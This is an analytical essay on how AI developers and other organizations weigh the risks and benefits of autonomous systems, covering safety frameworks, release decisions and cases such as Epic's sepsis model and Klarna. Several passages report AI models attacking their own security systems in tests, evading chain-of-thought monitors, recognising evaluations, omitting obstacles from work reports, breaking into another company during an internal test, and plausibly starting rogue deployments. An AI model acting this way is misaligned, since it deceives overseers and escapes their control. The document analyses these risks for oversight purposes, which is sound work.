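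But a vendor probably knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and "any lawful use" does not take that knowledge into account. A use can be lawful even if the model is not reliable enough for it, and the directive requires both a legal review and realistic tests. A company may also decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the military can then buy from someone else. The Pentagon could have kept its authority over the final decision and still required vendors to disclose known failure rates and the uses they advise against. Officials who approved a use despite a vendor's warning would then have to record why.

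## How AI companies decide to release and use agents

AI developers in the US can release a model without a regulator's approval, whereas a Pentagon program needs senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. The developer estimates the risk of its own model, decides how much risk is acceptable and chooses whether to release it. The leading companies have published the rules they follow in making these decisions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide what to do with models that could break into computer networks without human help.

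### Three companies' rules

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (as of September 2025). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
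|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar (every three to six months), or a significantly more capable model | A model that may reach a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold | A model that approaches a "critical capability level" |
| Evidence | Tests of abilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains | One report on capabilities and another on safeguards | Early-warning tests, then a safety case |
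| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Main test | Whether benefits justify the risks | Whether safeguards reduce the risk enough | Whether safeguards reduce the risk enough |

Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about benefit. The company must explain in its regular Risk Reports whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". If that judgment depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

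OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Read literally, this test holds a trivial product and one that could cure a disease to the same standard. In practice, the word "sufficiently" leaves room for the company to consider benefit without saying so. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

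Anthropic's test makes the trade-off visible, but the policy has no number or method for weighing it. The test also replaced a stricter rule. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it clearly leads the field with a model able to automate AI research, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

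Britain's workplace regulator, HSE, lets an employer weigh cost against benefit only when the risk is below a fixed limit. Anthropic's original commitment worked somewhat like such a limit, but the company now relies mostly on this kind of weighing.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

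Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute supported the concern. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

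On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its hacking ability was still a concern, but Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations had also had two months to repair their software.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model had also reached a similar level in the institute's tests. This reduced the risk that releasing Fable 5 would add, whether or not it influenced Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. If that estimate is right, withholding the model could give defenders a head start of only several months.

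The two steps resemble staged authorization, but Anthropic's policy contains no test for moving from one to the other. Its four capability thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons (at two levels), sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so the company had to judge this risk without a preset threshold.

### How OpenAI justified releasing a "Critical" model

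OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

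- Without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In tests by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

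The argument had to cover two dangers. One is that criminals could use the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on software that screens requests, and on detecting and stopping abusive users.

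The other danger is that the model itself does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. By the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 3%. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

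OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that this monitoring had become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. The company responded that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. That is relevant, but it makes OpenAI's case depend more on the model's behavior and less on an independent check.

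GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. OpenAI again rated the model Critical for cyberattacks (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). It was also the first model released outside the company to be rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI justified the release by saying it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". This compares the new safeguards with the old ones, but the decision required comparing them with the risk, which had also grown.

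The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists several results in OpenAI's system card that had worsened. OpenAI saw resistance to misuse decline and adjusted when the model refuses. The new model showed more signs of recognizing tests, was better at evading monitors in some tests, and more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for disclosing this but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

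The main benefit OpenAI cited was that such models "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do". But it first gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions, and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. These limits were reasonable, but they meant that much of the benefit of releasing the model to everyone had to come from ordinary uses such as coding, which the framework does not require OpenAI to weigh.

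### What outside testers found

On December 1, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had broken into, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

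GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row imply a success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions made the task easier, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

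The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Its result therefore supports OpenAI's Critical rating and, for the expected-value comparison, helps show how large the loss could be if the safeguards failed. It doesn't show how likely they are to fail, and OpenAI's case for release depends on them working. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. That is sensible advice even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, since other developers will probably build models with similar abilities.

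Another outside test did examine safeguards, and it led OpenAI to change the model. The biosecurity group SecureBio received early access on October 26 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its separate screening software switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological security screening. After receiving the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

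Every variant with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the model was probably not going to reach the public unprotected. But one layer of protection was much weaker than in earlier models, and tests of the complete product would not have revealed this. SecureBio delivered its final report only four days before the release, which would have left little time to fix a harder problem.

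### Agents at work inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, often before public release. Its main benefit is faster research. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps roughly as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. According to Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the success rate of the company's coding agent on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

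The same access that makes these agents useful also makes their failures more serious. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate how those companies train later systems and the evidence they use to judge safety. This could hide faults that an audit could find in ordinary software, such as a payment system. Customers and outside researchers, who can report problems with a public product, don't see agents that are only used internally.

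In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, which is late enough for the error to count as missed in the catch rate.

OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had protected the outside world better from its customers' agents than from its own. Such a gap can arise in ordinary research, because researchers need to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. A test without safeguards needs stronger isolation to compensate.

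The company paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protection against misuse after release.

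The most thorough outside look at internal deployment came before that incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

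The word "minimal" is important because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it hidden or using it to do serious damage. METR was also describing a plausible event, not one it had observed. But the assessment covered only one month, depended on the companies' cooperation, and ended more than five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

State laws now require some disclosure. GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act built on the companies' own frameworks. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour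 deadline for reporting safety incidents.

These duties give officials information about internal deployment but not the power to approve it. California's definition of a critical incident also centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at another company that hurt nobody might not qualify. The deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply and still report it long after it happened.

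### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR published a review of that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

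How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. An office might be safe from errors in its payment software because clerks catch them, or because the software can't yet reach the bank account. In the second case, the office is safe only until someone connects the account. At the doubling rate that METR estimates, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would more than triple between two Risk Reports published six months apart. A company that considers a risk low because its models have limited abilities therefore needs to specify which new ability would change that conclusion, and test for it more often than it publishes reports.

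The review also shows why outsiders need to see unpublished evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when the trust requests one, or when a report has significant redactions and covers a model able to automate AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. However, the policy does not require the company to answer those criticisms or change its decision.

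### What users approve

After release, customers make many of the decisions about autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code often set it to approve all actions automatically. Even when it asks for permission, users usually grant it. Anthropic reported in March 2026, when it introduced an automatic alternative to the permission prompts, that users approved 93% of requests.

Users approve about 13 requests for each one they reject, so review through these prompts takes a lot of effort per rejection. The high approval rate does not measure what share of bad requests users catch.

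OpenAI's monitoring of Astra suggests a way for users to review fewer actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags eight of the harmful ones along with 100 harmless ones. The user now reviews 108 actions instead of 10,000, and about one in 14 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. People detect more errors when errors are less rare, so the user would probably catch a larger share of those eight, but the two harmful actions the monitor missed would go ahead without review.

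If a customer's own software runs Astra through OpenAI's programming interface and nobody is available to review a flagged action, the task stops. This is the safer default, although it could cause problems for a customer whose agent stops halfway through an urgent job.

### What withholding a model costs

Developers argue that refusing to release a capable model also does harm. Defenders can't use it to fix their software, ordinary users lose its help, and attackers may soon get a similar model from someone else.

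The argument is sound but incomplete, because it compares only full release with no release. Anthropic's restricted release in April was a third option. The figures below are invented, and compare each option with a world in which nobody outside the company has the model.

| Option | Gain to defenders per month | Gain to other users | Harm from attackers | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
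| Give to selected defenders | $24 million | $0 | $5 million | $19 million |
| Release without safeguards | $30 million | $20 million | $80 million | −$30 million |
| Release with safeguards | $20 million | $18 million | $15 million | $23 million |

Withholding the model from everyone costs $19 million a month compared with giving it to selected defenders, so the developers are right that caution costs money. But releasing the model with safeguards is only better than restricting access if attackers do less than $19 million of harm a month. The decision therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which is much harder to measure than the model's abilities.

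A supporter of release can also argue that the company can correct a mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes misuse as relatively low-stakes when customers reach a model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model once misuse becomes clear. Small-scale misuse would probably come to light before anything worse happened.

That reply depends on the developer noticing misuse quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed its fastest attack on the simulated network in just over five hours, while OpenAI took a week to learn what its own models had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and evidence of how quickly it now detects misuse would do more to justify a general release than another test of the model's capabilities.

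## Why expected benefits fail to appear

An organization takes on the added risk of autonomy as soon as it turns the system on, but it may not know for months whether it is getting the benefit it expected. Forecasts of benefit go wrong for several reasons, and a fairly cheap measurement before approval would often have exposed the problem.

### A vendor's accuracy and a hospital's patients

Sepsis is a severe response to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

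In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would get 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

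The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Clinicians already knew about most of the sepsis cases it flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

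The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition by recognizing patients doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. But the benefit to a hospital depends on what the model adds to what clinicians notice unaided, so an alert that arrives after they have acted doesn't help.

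Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned copy that ran silently at three Boston-area hospitals.

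| Model and setting | AUC reported by Epic | AUC measured | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Revised, four health systems | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Revised and untuned, Boston area | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The improvement is real, since the revised model also beat the original on the same patients at all four health systems. At two of them, it did better than Epic had reported. But the study did not test whether the model saved lives. The results also varied enough between sites that Wong, Currey and colleagues urge every hospital to run its own test.

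The figures in the table also understate the number of false alarms, because they count each patient once while staff receive alerts throughout a stay. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to spare staff, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

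This kind of silent run would have revealed the original model's weakness before any clinician saw an alert. At Michigan's patient volume, about six weeks would have been enough to estimate the share of missed cases to within five percentage points.

### Developers who felt faster

A benefit can also be missing without users noticing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 software developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

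| Estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase in time was 2% to 39%. Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is also a benefit and may be why they thought it was saving them time.

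The blogger lmorchard objected that the sample was small and the scenario very specific. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They think AI could be much more helpful in small new projects or unfamiliar code, where the developer has less of an advantage over it. Inexperience with Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

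The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others.

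Newer tools have sped up work further. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot used only one task and had no group working without AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes a METR assessment that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

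People do not become better at judging their own gains as their tools improve. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the gap may come from tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't need. METR suspects that even the lower figures may be too high, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, because it thought the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk".

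An organization that wants to measure its own gain should randomly assign tasks to be done with or without the system while its staff are still willing to work without it. METR's second trial suggests that this willingness doesn't last long.

### Work that moves instead of disappearing

A gain on one task can produce a much smaller gain for the whole organization. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%. People still had to do much of the work between writing the code and releasing it.

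A gap of that size can arise simply because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up 36% of the work on a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise it by only 56%. An organization that knows how its staff spend their time can do this calculation before it buys anything.

The work left to people can also grow. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A manager who counted only the code would have seen a success and missed the extra work for reviewers and the people who handle incidents.

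The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare errors, and without practice they lose the skills needed to take over. Better automation gives them less practice and leaves them harder cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training, which a budget that treats operators' wages as savings will leave out.

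### Global Hawk and the U-2

Taking the pilot out of an aircraft does not always save money. The US Air Force expected the Global Hawk, an uncrewed high-altitude surveillance aircraft made by Northrop Grumman, to replace the U-2, a spy plane that first flew in the 1950s. But in January 2012 the Air Force proposed retiring the main version of the Global Hawk, Block 30, and keeping the U-2. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter said the Global Hawk had "priced itself out of" its mission.

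AIN's *U.S. Air Force Defends Global Hawk Grounding Decision* (2012) reports that the Global Hawk and the piloted U-2 each cost about $32,000 an hour to operate. The Global Hawk had no pilot on board but still needed people on the ground to operate and maintain it. It could stay in the air longer than the U-2, but its sensors were not as good, and the Air Force could not justify the cost of improving them. By the end of 2010, the Global Hawk's average procurement cost per aircraft had also risen to 22.8% above a baseline that the Pentagon had already reset in 2007 after an earlier overrun.

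Northrop disputed how the Air Force calculated the hourly cost, and an industry source told Breaking Defense (2012) that the Global Hawk would cost $1 billion to $2 billion less than the U-2 over six years. The company also lobbied Congress, which kept the Global Hawk flying, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Gift Economy* (2013).

Two years later the Air Force reversed its position and proposed to retire the U-2. StrategyPage's *Global Hawk Makes A Comeback* (2014) explains that the Global Hawk was flying more, so its overhead was divided over more hours. It adds that contractor support had become $14,000 an hour cheaper, largely because the aircraft was more reliable. By 2015 Northrop claimed that the Global Hawk cost half as much per hour as the U-2. Dragon Lady Today's *THE COST-PER-FLYING HOUR DEBATE* (2015) objected that outsiders could not check this, since the Army,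 Navy and Air Force each calculated hourly costs differently.

The Air Force's judgments in 2012 and 2014 may both have been right at the time, because the cost per flying hour depends on how much a fleet flies. Suppose a fleet has fixed costs of $100 million a year and each flying hour adds $12,000. The average cost is $32,000 an hour at 5,000 hours a year, but $22,000 at 10,000 hours. A new system usually starts with low use and immature maintenance. Before ordering the fleet, the Air Force could have calculated the cost at several levels of use, including all the ground staff, to find how many hours the Global Hawk had to fly to be cheaper than the U-2.

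Knowing the cost of equivalent performance would have been just as useful, because an hour of Global Hawk flight could not fully replace an hour of U-2 flight if the mission needed the U-2's sensors.

### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These made up two-thirds of its customer-service chats and, by the company's estimate, equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

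Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's later statements do not support the many commentators who took this as proof that the assistant had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The savings seem to have been real, by Klarna's account, but the company had not counted the loss of quality when it valued them.

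Satisfaction had been equal at the start, but quality still fell. One possible explanation is that the assistant and the human agents dealt with different problems. Suppose that human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones, while an AI satisfies 85% of customers with easy questions. If the AI takes most of the easy questions, and half of those left for the human agents are hard, the agents will satisfy only 75% of their customers. The AI will look ten percentage points better, though it is five points worse on easy questions. The comparison between two minutes and 11 could mislead in the same way.

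Klarna could have checked this by randomly assigning a sample of similar chats to human agents or the assistant, then finding out weeks later whether each problem had stayed solved and whether the customer had left. If the AI saves $2 a chat and a lost customer costs $200, even one extra lost customer in every 100 chats cancels the saving.

### The optimizer's curse

Benefits can fall short of expectations even if nobody exaggerates and every estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler's 2006 decision analysis paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, explains why.

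Suppose an office is choosing among three payment systems, each of which would save $100,000 a year. The office's estimate for each system is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low, so the estimates are unbiased. The office chooses the system with the highest estimate.

There are eight equally likely combinations of high and low estimates. In seven of them, at least one system appears to save $120,000, and in the eighth they all appear to save $80,000. The average estimate for the chosen system is therefore

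7/8 × $120,000 + 1/8 × $80,000 = $115,000.

The office will get $100,000, so the benefit will fall short of its estimate by $15,000 on average. With ten systems to choose from, the average shortfall would be almost $20,000, because at least one estimate would nearly always be too high.

The same thing happens when the options differ in value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that second estimate is right on average. Since no option is worth more than the best one, the chosen option's estimate must, on average, be at least as high as its true value. It is strictly higher on average whenever errors in the estimates could lead the office to choose a worse option.

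The curse can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the office could instead keep an established system that is known to save $110,000. It would switch to a new system in seven cases out of eight, and each switch would reduce its savings by $10,000 a year. Autonomous systems are often the new option, and their benefits are harder to estimate than those of the process they replace, so they are more likely to be chosen because of an error.

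Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. In the simplest case,

revised estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation errors. If similar projects have saved $100,000 on average, and the true savings vary as much as the errors do, w is one half and an estimate of $140,000 becomes $120,000. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. Critics can fairly object that an organization may have no similar projects from which to calculate a prior average. In that case it can test the chosen system again with new data. The second estimate does not have the same bias, because it played no part in the choice.

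### A forecast that was too low

Benefits sometimes exceed the forecast. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, had to steer itself, as the rover's landing craft did. NASA planned up to five test flights over 30 days in 2021, but Ingenuity made 72 over almost three years and scouted terrain for the rover. It cost about $80 million to build, so the extra flights reduced the building cost per flight from $16 million to about $1.1 million.

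The forecast was low partly because the experiment needed only five flights to succeed, so nobody had needed to estimate how long the helicopter might last. NASA could test on Earth whether it would fly in thin air, but could learn how it would withstand years of Martian dust and cold only by extending the mission in steps as the flights succeeded. The helicopter damaged its rotor blades on its last flight, in January 2024, after its navigation system found too few features in the sand below. Perseverance's visual odometry failed in a similar way on featureless ground later that year.

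An organization discovers such an underestimate only if it approves the proposal. It can look for others by running small, reversible trials of a few proposals it narrowly rejected.

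## Who gains, who bears the losses and who approves

The comparisons so far have mostly counted everyone's gains and losses. An organization making its own decision has reason to count mainly those that affect its own finances. If other people bear part of the loss, it will accept failure rates that are too high for society as a whole.

### Two break-even conditions

Suppose a company tests self-driving cars with two people in each. Removing the second person would save B per car each year but add a probability p of a fatal crash. The crash would cost L in total, including the harm to the victim. Society gains from the change only if

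B > p × L, or p < B / L.

If the company pays only a share a of the loss, it gains whenever

B > a × p × L, or p < B / (a × L).

Suppose autonomy saves a company $40,000 per car each year, a fatal crash costs $12 million and the company pays a quarter of that. Society as a whole breaks even if autonomy adds 0.33 percentage points to each car's annual risk of a fatal crash, while the company breaks even at 1.33 points. If the added risk is 0.5 points, the company gains $25,000 per car each year and society as a whole loses $20,000.

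The share *a* can be low even when the law makes the company liable for all the harm it causes, because no company can pay more than it owns. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, calls parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". They take up harmful activities too often and have too little reason to be careful. Dari-Mattiacci (2004) also applies the term when a statute limits liability. A contract can have a similar effect, as Doctronic's $200 cap on damages might have had.

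The mismatch can also make people too cautious. An organization that keeps only a share b of the benefit goes ahead when p < (b × B) / (a × L), so it refuses too often if b is smaller than a. A government certifying officer who must repay wrong payments, but keeps none of the savings from faster payment, has an incentive to check every invoice. This is presumably why US law protects officers who rely on approved sampling in good faith.

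### What liability, insurance and regulation change

The table applies five arrangements to the same company, which saves $40,000 per car if it drops the second person.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost of dropping the second person | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, but only $3 million to pay with | $15,000 | Drops the person |
| Full liability and enough money to pay | $60,000 | Keeps the person |
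| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can check staffing | $60,000 in higher premiums | Keeps the person |
| Compulsory full insurance, but the insurer cannot check | Nothing, since the premium stays the same | Drops the person |
| A regulator requires two people | Not permitted | Keeps the person |

Insurers that ignore precautions give a company even less reason to take them than limited assets do. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe it but otherwise weakens it. Even when they cannot observe it, the premium may deter a company from starting an activity that does more harm than good, though it may also shut out small companies whose activity is worthwhile.

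A regulator's rule works even if the company has little money, but it can stay in force after it has stopped being useful. If better software cut the added risk to 0.1%, the second person would cost $40,000 a year to prevent an expected loss of $12,000.

Insurance for AI agents currently resembles the fourth row. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that most of the risk is covered, without being priced, by policies written for other purposes, such as cyber and professional liability. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

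*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes charging for each use of an AI system, with a premium that rises with the difficulty of verifying the task. If the work cannot cover that premium, expansion is premature. The price thus applies society's break-even condition. Setting it requires detailed records of what agents do, which traditional insurers lack. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to fill that gap by connecting the losses an insurer would have to price with agents' observable behavior and their customers' exposure.

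Insurers can also stop covering AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but that insurers were adding exclusions as losses mounted. The company must bear any excluded loss itself, and victims bear whatever exceeds the company's assets.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, reconstructs the crash and the decisions that preceded it.

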